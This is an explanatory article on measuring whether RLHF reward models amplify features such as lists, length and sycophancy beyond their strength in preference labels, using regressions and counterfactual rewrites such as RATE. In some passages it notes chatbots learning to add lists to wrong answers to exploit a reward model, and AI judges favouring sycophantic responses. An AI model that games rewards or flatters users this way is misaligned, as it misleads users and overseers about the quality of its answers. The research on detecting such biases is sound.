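# Measuring whether a reward model amplifies a feature beyond its strength in the preference labels

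## What does it mean for a reward model to amplify a feature?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The chatbot then trains against the reward model's scores, because people couldn't read every response that the training produces.

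Reward models often give high scores to properties that have little to do with quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong). The people who compared the answers may have favoured long or agreeable ones, and the reward model may have learned that preference at the same strength. Or they may have favoured such answers slightly, while the reward model favours them a lot. Only the second case is amplification, and distinguishing it from the first requires measuring the people's judgements as well as the reward model's.

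### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another AI system judged better. Raters sometimes grade responses from 1 to 5 or rank several at once, but developers usually convert these judgments into pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For example, a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

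The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. If a rater picks an answer with a tidy list, the label is the same whether they picked it for the list or for the facts in it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) identifies this missing information as the way unwanted tendencies in the judgements get into reward models unnoticed.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single score. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

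$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that A is preferred to B, a margin of 1 to about 73%, and a margin of 2 to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only relative to another score.

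Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the chosen response and 0.2 to the rejected one. The margin is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1 and the loss about 1.31. Each training step changes the model's parameters to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response. The update is stronger when the label contradicts the current scores (the slope of the loss is 0.73 in magnitude, against 0.27 when the label agrees). When raters disagree over similar pairs, the updates move the margin in opposite directions and it settles somewhere in between.

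A feature is a measurable property of a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies five: length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It measures length by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and structure with a yes-or-no flag for lists. Other features, such as helpfulness, also depend on the prompt. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, gives the example of a recipe, which helps someone who asked about cooking but not someone who asked about history.

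If a reward model were just a weighted sum of features, researchers could read its weight for lists directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, shows that training such a model would amount to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. A reward model built from a language model has no single weight for lists. A list may affect the score through many parts of the network at once, so researchers have to estimate its effect from the scores.

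For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a list, only mixed pairs, in which exactly one response has the feature, give direct evidence about the preference for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) similarly note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can shift the reward of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones.

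### Amplification and its alternatives

Measuring amplification means comparing a feature's label effect with its model effect. The label effect is how much the feature raises the log-odds that a response is labeled as preferred, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is preferred and the probability that it is not. The model effect is how much the feature raises the reward model's score for a response. The two effects are comparable because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second.

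Amplification is a model effect larger than the matching label effect, both defined and scaled in the same way. "Matching" matters a good deal here. An effect measured without holding other properties of the responses fixed (a marginal effect) can differ from one measured with, say, accuracy held fixed (a conditional effect), and a marginal effect on one side with a conditional effect on the other proves nothing. With invented numbers, the possible outcomes look like this:

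| Label effect | Model effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Amplification |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Inheritance |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Attenuation |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | Reversal |
| 0 | 0.5 | The labels do not favour the feature at all |

The same terms apply to a feature that raters dislike. If jargon has a strength of -0.4 in the labels and -0.9 in the reward model, the reward model amplifies the dislike.

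The idea is older than reward models for chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied systems that describe images. In their training set, 66% of the images of a man or a woman cooking showed a woman. In the trained system's predictions the share was 84%, and they called the excess bias amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) later refined the measure to also distinguish whether the person's gender influences the predicted activity or the activity influences the predicted gender. A value of zero on such a measure means that the model adds nothing to the bias in its data, but its predictions can still be biased, as *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) cautions.

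For reward models, the standard of comparison is a faithful reward model, a hypothetical one whose margins equal the log-odds of the labels. If the labels favour lists a little, its margins favour lists by the same amount, so it amplifies nothing. A faithful reward model can still be a bad one. If the raters fall for flattery, it rewards flattery as much as they do. Some sets of labels also can't be matched exactly by any reward model. If most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three majorities.

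The last row of the table should have its own name in any analysis, because the labels there contain nothing to amplify. A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps preferences from it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings. They then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Across data sets of different sizes, mitigating it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. (Their title uses "inherit" for what comes from the base model,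 whereas the table above uses it for what comes from the labels.) Christian and colleagues did not measure a label effect, and ordinary preference pairs may hold little evidence about one-word answers. Still, both reward models were trained on the same labels, which imply a single label effect, so models that differ this much cannot both match it.

### Why the origin matters

When a reward model only inherits a feature from its labels, the likely source is the raters, their instructions or the choice of responses they compared. Training more carefully on the same labels will not help, so the fix is to collect better ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a case where something systematically shifts raters' choices, moving the probability of preferring one response from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits both probabilities exactly raises its margin by about 0.12,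 which equals the rise in the log-odds, so it inherits the shift without amplifying it.

Amplification suggests that a feature's extra strength comes from how the model learns. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that, in image classification, the strength of amplification correlated with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict. A list is easier to recognise than a factual error, so reward models might rely on lists in the same way, but this extrapolates from image classification and would need its own test.

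Correcting a reward model for a feature it doesn't amplify can make it worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by adding training pairs in which they had rewritten the rejected response to show the unwanted feature. They then measured miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the majority of human judges. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Their explanation is that the original reward models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the treatment pushed them away from the human rate.

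Some remedies change the reward model regardless of where the effect came from. *From Constitutions to Control* reports a reward model built on explicit criteria that had a positive weight for sycophancy, although the AI-made labels it was trained on followed a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The remedy was to refit the model without allowing positive weights for undesirable behaviour. That works well enough when a feature should have no effect or a negative one. It is less obvious that it suits lists, since readers often have good reason to prefer them. Removing only the excess requires knowing how much of the effect the labels support.

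A large model effect alone is therefore evidence of neither inheritance nor amplification. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the list-formatted version of a response 89.5% of the time, yet structure was the feature on which the models came closest to human judgement. That comparison used new human judgements of edited responses, not the training labels. A small model effect doesn't rule out amplification either, because the label effect may be smaller still.

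### Three stages that share one word

Writers on RLHF use "amplification" for effects at different stages of the process. The definition above concerns the first stage, in which the reward model is trained on the preference labels.

At the second stage, a developer trains the chatbot, or policy, to obtain high scores from the reward model. Even a faithful reward model can lead to a policy that uses lists far more than the raters' choices would suggest, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses "amplifies" for this second-stage effect. Shapira and colleagues also analyse the first stage and conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences "rather than a failure of the reward modeling process". But their analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model with unlimited capacity, which comes close to assuming a faithful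 one. They acknowledge that real reward models fall short of this, so their conclusion should not count as evidence that real reward models do not amplify.

The third stage is the policy's own drift, a change in its behaviour that the reward does not account for. Clear cases are hard to find, but the closest may come from *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built eight versions of a reward model with altered rewards for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, and then trained policies against each. Under two versions, responses grew so much longer that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, although length was not among the altered features. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that such an edit can raise the reward for longer responses as a side effect, in which case the increase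 in length belongs to the second stage.

### A running example

Suppose that in each of 1,000 mixed pairs, one response uses a list and the other does not. The response with the list is more accurate in 700 pairs, and labelers preferred it in 560 of those. It is less accurate in the other 300, and labelers preferred it in 75 of those. A reward model trained on these labels adds 0.5 to the score of any response that contains a list, regardless of accuracy. Does the reward model amplify the list feature?

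Raters chose the list in 635 of the 1,000 comparisons, but the list usually had the better facts. When it had the worse facts, they rejected it in 225 of 300 comparisons. The answer depends on how much of the 635 is due to the lists themselves, and on how a count of choices translates into points of reward.

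## How strongly do the labels favour the feature?

Researchers can measure a label effect in three ways. They can count how often the labels favour the response with the feature, adjust that count for other properties of the responses, or ask new people to judge pairs in which only the feature differs. The three results can differ a lot for the same feature.

### The raw choice rate

The raw choice rate is the share of mixed pairs in which the label favours the response with the feature, whatever the rater's reason. It depends on which comparisons raters happened to make. Its log-odds are the marginal label effect, which in the running example is ln(635/365), or about 0.55.

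Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this rate in 2,500 pairs from the training data of the reward models they studied. When only one response used a list, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time (log-odds of about 0.64). When only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time (log-odds of about 0.18).

For a feature such as length, which varies by degree, a single rate hides a lot. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of their pairs, but that figure treats a gap of five words like a gap of five hundred. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard based on users' choices between chatbots, breaks the rate down by the size of the gap. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000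 tokens longer won 67%. (Users could also call both responses good or both bad, so the two figures need not add up to 100%.)

Pairs whose responses don't differ on the feature can also distort a comparison between data sets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user in three collections of human judgements: HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. In HH-RLHF the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap in Chatbot Arena was smaller, at 8.6 points, but more of its pairs had equally agreeable responses (51.8%, against 39.6% in HH-RLHF). Among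 the pairs that did differ, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

### The adjusted rate

An adjusted rate is for a narrower question: how much does the feature raise the chance of being chosen when the two responses are alike in certain other respects? The usual tool is a logistic regression of the label on the differences between responses A and B:

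$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta f + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\Delta x_k$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the feature's value in A minus its value in B. For a yes-or-no feature, it is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. Each $\Delta x_k$ is the same difference for another property (a covariate), such as word count or accuracy.

The coefficient $\beta$ is the conditional label effect, the log-odds that the feature adds when the covariates are equal. Each $\gamma_k$ is the log-odds added for every unit by which A exceeds B in that covariate. The intercept $\alpha$ measures any tendency to choose the first response. Many data sets store every pair with the chosen response first, so analysts need to shuffle the order before fitting, because otherwise the outcome is the same in every row and there is nothing to predict.

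Both responses share the prompt, so properties of the prompt cancel out of the differences, but they can still change $\beta$. For example, annotators may prefer agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. A regression has to allow for this with an interaction term (the product of $\Delta f$ and the prompt property) or with separate fits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues split their pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, more agreeable responses had an advantage of 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the advantages were 23.4 and −2.3 points. A single coefficient for agreement would average over such cases, and a reward model could match that average while rewarding agreement with false claims far too much.

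### Solving the running example

The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Let A be the response with the list in every pair, and suppose that raters don't favour a response for being shown first. The accuracy difference is +1 when the list response is more accurate and −1 when it is less accurate.

| List response is | Pairs | List chosen | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 700 | 560 | 80% | 1.39 |
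| Less accurate | 300 | 75 | 25% | −1.10 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 635 | 63.5% | 0.55 |

The regression then comes down to two equations:

$$\beta + \gamma = 1.39, \qquad \beta - \gamma = -1.10$$

Adding them gives a list effect $\beta$ of about 0.14, and subtracting them gives an accuracy effect $\gamma$ of about 1.24. Between two equally accurate responses, raters would choose the one with the list about 53.6% of the time, so most of the 63.5% came from accuracy.

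The 53.6% is a prediction, since no pair in the example had equal accuracy. It assumes that a list adds the same amount to a response's log-odds of being preferred whether the response is more or less accurate than its rival. These pairs can't test that assumption, because two coefficients will always fit two groups exactly. Pairs in which both responses have a list, or neither does, would help test it, because they measure the effect of accuracy separately.

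The reward model in the example adds 0.5 for a list when the response's accuracy stays the same. This should be compared with the conditional label effect of 0.14, which also holds accuracy fixed. The reward model therefore amplifies lists, by a factor of about 3.5. Comparing the 0.5 with the marginal label effect of 0.55 would make the reward model look faithful, but the marginal effect does not hold accuracy fixed.

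In general, the label effect and the model effect should either both be marginal or both be conditional on the same properties. The marginal model effect would be the reward model's average margin in favour of the list responses across the same 1,000 pairs, including any part of that margin due to accuracy.

A reward model can match the marginal effect in the labels and still overvalue the feature. A faithful reward model would give 0.14 for the list and add or subtract 1.24 for accuracy. Since the list response is more accurate in 70% of pairs and less accurate in 30%, its average margin is 0.14 + 1.24 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 0.64. (This differs from 0.55 because an average of log-odds is generally not the log-odds of the average rate.) A reward model that gives 0.5 for the list and 0.35 for accuracy has an average margin of 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.4, also about 0.64, but it overvalues lists by a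 factor of about 3.5 and gives accuracy less than a third of its proper weight.

Training might produce a model like that if the model can't recognise accuracy at all. It would then achieve the lowest loss on these pairs by adding 0.55 for a list, because a list is decent evidence that an answer is more accurate. But it would also add 0.55 when someone puts a list into a wrong answer, and a chatbot trained against it can learn to do that.

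### What published label regressions have found

The best-known example is LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which aimed to rank the chatbots in Chatbot Arena without rewarding them for presentation. Its regression had a coefficient for each chatbot's strength and further coefficients for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the sum of the two responses' values, so that a 20-token gap counts for more between 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520, and then normalised the result.

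When the regression included only the formatting features, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, and reduced the coefficients for headers from 0.044 to 0.024 and for bold text from 0.056 to 0.019. The coefficient for length stayed high at 0.249. The list effect estimated from the same votes is therefore more than three times as large without the length control as with it, so the choice of controls could change whether a reward model appears to amplify lists.

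The standard reference for sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% is an increase of about 0.24 in log-odds. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest.

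In that regression, responses that match the user's stated beliefs also tend to match the implied ones, so the model can split the effect between the two features in many ways that fit almost equally well. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported the combined effect. They also used a Bayesian prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero. By a rough calculation, for a feature that differs in a fifth of the pairs, the prior lowers the estimate by about 0.13, which is large beside an effect of 0.24. Comparing a label effect shrunk in this way with an unshrunk reward model effect will make a faithful reward model look as if it amplifies the feature.

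Both analyses started from features that the researchers had thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead let a sparse autoencoder find them. This is a network that describes each pair with a handful of active features out of a longer list, and a language model then put each feature into words. They regressed the labels of seven data sets on these features, holding the difference in word count fixed. Because they standardised the features, a coefficient $\beta$ means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of being chosen by $e^\beta$. They also report the average change in the predicted win rate. (Statisticians call this an "average marginal effect", but with length held fixed it is a conditional effect in the sense used here.)

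In the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. LMSYS, which also controlled for length, found only small formatting coefficients on the same platform. The two analyses used different units and prompts, and LMSYS controlled for the strength of each chatbot, while Movva and colleagues did not. If stronger chatbots also format more, some of the 19 points are due to their strength. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate the labels there and their features were unlikely to capture it. In the running example, this would exclude many of the pairs in which accuracy matters most.

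### Confounders, mediators and the choice of controls

A confounder is a property that influences the choice and tends to accompany the feature, but isn't caused by the feature. Accuracy is the confounder in the running example, and leaving it out of the regression raises the apparent list effect from 0.14 to 0.55. A regression can only adjust for measured confounders. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better. Unless the data record the quality of the reasoning, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of better reasoning.

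An odd coefficient can sometimes be a sign of confounding. When Scale AI included loading time in its regression, it found that users preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate the wait with more careful thinking, but acknowledges that an unmeasured confounder could explain the result. If a regression gives a positive coefficient to a property that few people would want for itself, its other coefficients are somewhat suspect too. A reward model receives only text, so it has no information about how long a response took to load.

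Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower in Community Alignment. Hostility to the subject seemed an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The coefficient is correct for those prompts, but it would poorly predict how people judge the same material when they have asked about the environment.

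A mediator is a property through which the feature has its effect. For example, a longer answer may be better because it contains more information, in which case controlling for information removes part of the effect of length. Suppose that 100 extra words raise the log-odds of being chosen by 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from the information in them. With information held fixed, the effect of length is 0.05. The right benchmark is 0.05 if the test lengthens responses with filler, and the total effect of 0.30 if it adds useful detail.

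Preference pairs alone often can't show whether a property is a confounder or a mediator. For example, the list coefficient fell from 0.111 to 0.031. If long answers tend to contain lists, length is a confounder and the lower figure is closer to the truth. If writers add words to build a list, length is partly a mediator and the lower figure leaves out part of the effect of lists. The first explanation may hold for some pairs and the second for others.

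The choice of controls therefore depends partly on what the analyst considers spurious. LMSYS calls the definition of a confounder "to some extent up to our interpretation". LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later expanded the platform's list of style features to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative the tone is. An analyst who regards lists as decoration might well hold ease of reading fixed, but one who values lists because they make instructions easier to follow should not, since that would remove the benefit.

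A sensible precaution is to estimate both the label effect and the model effect under each of several defensible sets of controls. If the model effect is larger under every set, the finding of amplification doesn't depend on one contested choice. If it is larger under only some, the disagreement is about which properties to control for, and more preference pairs of the same kind won't resolve it.

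### Fresh judgements on edited responses

For the third benchmark, researchers edit a response so that, ideally, only the feature changes, and ask people which version they prefer. This estimates how people react to the feature itself without having to measure every confounder. For each of five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 such pairs and used the majority judgement.

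A benchmark rate based on majority votes can overstate how often a single rater chooses the version with the feature. If each rater chooses the list version with probability 60%, a majority of three chooses it 64.8% of the time. This matters because training labels often record only one rater's choice.

A larger limitation is that the new judges are not the people who labelled the training data, and the edited responses are not the ones those people compared. If a reward model favours lists more than the new judges do, it may have amplified the preference in its training labels, or it may have accurately learned the preferences of labellers who liked lists more. Fresh judgements measure only how far the reward model departs from the new judges, so testing for amplification requires the training labels themselves.

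Who the judges are can matter a good deal. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between truthful responses and separately written, persuasive sycophantic ones. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, and they were not allowed to look anything up. HH-RLHF raters, by contrast, were instructed to choose as if they had written the request themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in role help explain why preferences about agreement with the user differ across their three collections.

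Even within a single data set, annotators can disagree about a feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although paragraphs are the least preferred feature in the data set as a whole. The label effect averages over both groups, and a small panel of new judges could easily contain a different mix.

### Labels from people and labels from other models

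Many preference labels come from language models. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version of a response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. If a developer labels training pairs like these with a judge that prefers the sycophantic version 80% of the time, the label effect is about 1.39. A reward model that also adds 1.39 for sycophancy has not amplified it beyond the labels. The effect among people is close to zero, so the excess over human preference came from the judge's labels.

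An AI judge's instructions seem to affect how strongly it favours agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against the resulting grades. Criteria that emphasised a value led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than paired criteria that played it down. However, they had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that grading criteria can have this effect than of any general tendency in AI judges.

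With AI labels, the researcher can run the same judge, with the same instructions, on the edited pairs used to test the reward model. The researcher can then compare the label effect and the model effect on identical pairs, without needing a regression to remove confounders. The raters behind a human data set are rarely available to label the edited pairs.

Many training sets mix human and AI labels. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Their regression covers only human helpfulness labels, so it can't serve as the full benchmark for that model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in their training data as human, but the data combine several existing collections. Anyone using the 65.5% figure for lists as a measure of human taste would first need to check who or what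 labelled each collection. The figure can still serve as a benchmark for detecting amplification, whoever made the labels, provided that the reward models were trained on those labels and that the model effect is also marginal.

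## How strongly does the reward model respond to the feature?

The model effect is easier to measure than the label effect. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, and researchers can give it any text, including responses that no rater saw. They can compare the scores of existing responses, or edit a response and measure how much its score changes.

### Comparing the scores of existing responses

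The simplest measure is the mean gap, which is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of responses without it. Like a raw choice rate, it is also affected by other differences between the responses. Suppose a reward model ignores lists and gives 1.5 points to the more accurate response in each pair and 0 to the other. In the 1,000 mixed pairs of the running example, the list response is more accurate in 700 pairs, so list responses average 1.05 points. The response without a list is more accurate in the other 300, so responses without lists average 0.45. The mean gap for lists is 0.6, even though adding or removing a list would never change a score.

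A regression can correct for this if the data record accuracy. It has the same terms as the label regression, but the outcome is now the reward margin:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\,\Delta f + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\Delta x_k + \varepsilon$$

The outcome is a number rather than a choice, so analysts can use ordinary least squares. They don't need an intercept, because the reward model scores each response separately and their order can't affect the scores. In the example, $\beta + \gamma = 1.5$ when the list response is more accurate and $\beta - \gamma = -1.5$ when it is less accurate, so the list effect $\beta$ is 0, the correct value. If the analyst leaves accuracy out, $\beta$ goes back to 0.6.

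Some properties are easy to include in this regression. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and paragraphing by counting paragraph breaks. Accuracy and tone are much harder to measure, and leaving them out causes the same confounding as in the label regression.

Mean gaps can also mislead when they pool responses to different prompts. Bradley–Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A reward model could add 2 points to the score of every travel plan, and nothing to arithmetic answers, without changing any predicted choice. If travel plans contain lists more often than arithmetic answers do, those 2 points would raise the mean gap for lists. The 2 points cancel out in margins between responses to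 the same prompt.

### Counterfactual sensitivity

Editing responses gets around confounding here, as it does with human judges. In a perfect counterfactual pair, the two versions differ only in the feature, so any difference in reward must come from the feature. Counterfactual sensitivity is the average of this difference. Reber and colleagues define it as an average treatment effect (ATE), a term from the statistics of experiments:

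$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is the version of the response with the feature, $Y(0)$ is the version without it, and $R$ is the reward. The average covers all responses in the test set.

The measured effect can depend on whether the original response had the feature. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that originally had the feature, and measures how the reward changes when an editor removes it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers responses that lacked the feature, and measures the change when an editor adds it. Both subtract the reward without the feature from the reward with it, so a positive number means that the feature raises the reward.

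Suppose that removing the list from a response lowers its reward by 0.2 points on average, because the remaining prose is still clear, while adding a list to a response without one raises it by 0.8. If 400 of 1,000 responses have lists, the average effect is 0.2 for responses with lists (the ATT), 0.8 for those without (the ATU), and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 overall (the ATE). The ATU is probably the right number for predicting whether a chatbot that seldom uses lists will learn to use them. Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially for real reward models, and they see no general reason to expect the two to agree.

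*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models, or explainers, to propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. A rewriter then added the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one. With the fully trained explainers, across three reward models, additions raised the reward in 53% to 65% of cases and removals lowered it in 46% to 59%. Additions succeeded more often in eight of the nine combinations of explainer and reward model. The reward models may respond more to additions, but the same pattern would appear if the rewriter slightly improved every text it touched, since that would help additions raise the score and keep removals from lowering it.

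Researchers also differ over what "only the feature changes" should mean. Reber and colleagues want the two versions to be identical in all other respects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal counterfactual in which other properties may change if the edited attribute causes them to. If an editor adds an explanation and the response becomes longer, this definition includes the effect of the extra length, whereas Reber and colleagues' excludes it. The same choice arises for mediators in the labels, and the label effect and the model effect need to use the same definition.

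### Rewriting twice

Since nobody can edit thousands of responses by hand, researchers usually ask a language model to do it. The language model seldom changes only what they asked for. It corrects spelling, tidies the layout and replaces informal phrases, and the reward model responds to all of that as well. RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, deals with the problem by rewriting each response twice:

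1. Start with a response whose feature value is known, such as a long answer.
2. Ask the language model to switch the feature and change nothing else, which gives a short version. Call this the switched version.
3. Ask it to switch the feature back, which gives a long version again. Call this the restored version.
4. Score the switched and restored versions, and ignore the score of the original.

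Both of the scored versions have been through the rewriter, so both should have the corrected spelling and the tidier layout. Let $w$ be 1 if the original response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of such responses. The estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{w=1}\big[R(\text{restored}) - R(\text{switched})\big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{w=0}\big[R(\text{switched}) - R(\text{restored})\big]$$

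$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + n_0\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}}{n_1 + n_0}$$

Reber and colleagues illustrate the correction with film reviews. The feature is whether a review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model, and they put typos into the reviews that do. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, corrects typos without being asked. These are the rewards for two of their reviews:

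| Original review | Original | Switched | Restored | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, the estimate compares the original with the switched version. Starting with a vowel then appears to lower the first review's score by 2 points, but the typos account for the entire difference. RATE compares two versions without typos and finds no difference. Averaged over the two reviews, the estimates are −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with RATE. In the other review, GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and kept the change in the second, so both versions that RATE compares contain it.

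The same thing happens in less artificial data. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of answers to Reddit questions, with the reward model ArmoRM's scores for each version. One of them, a mostly lower-case answer about first-person shooters, gained 0.038 when GPT-4o lengthened it but lost only 0.007 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain seems to have come from GPT-4o tidying the text. Across the eight answers, the longer versions score about 0.019 higher on average with one rewrite and 0.002 higher with RATE. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriter.

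### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two main assumptions, and that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses. The proof also requires bounded rewards and independently sampled responses. They divide the properties of a response into the feature $w$, properties $z$ that the rewriter never changes (such as topic), and properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling).

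The first assumption is that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it is adding or removing the feature, $\xi$ comes from the same distribution. The second is that the reward is additive:

$$R = R_{\text{feature}}(x, w, z) + R_{\text{other}}(x, \xi)$$

For a response that had the feature, the average difference between the restored and switched versions is then

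$$R_{\text{feature}}(x,1,z) - R_{\text{feature}}(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{other}}(x,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{other}}(x,\xi')]$$

where $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the changeable properties after one and two rewrites. They have the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel and only the effect of the feature remains. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same change every time, as long as its changes are the same on average in both directions.

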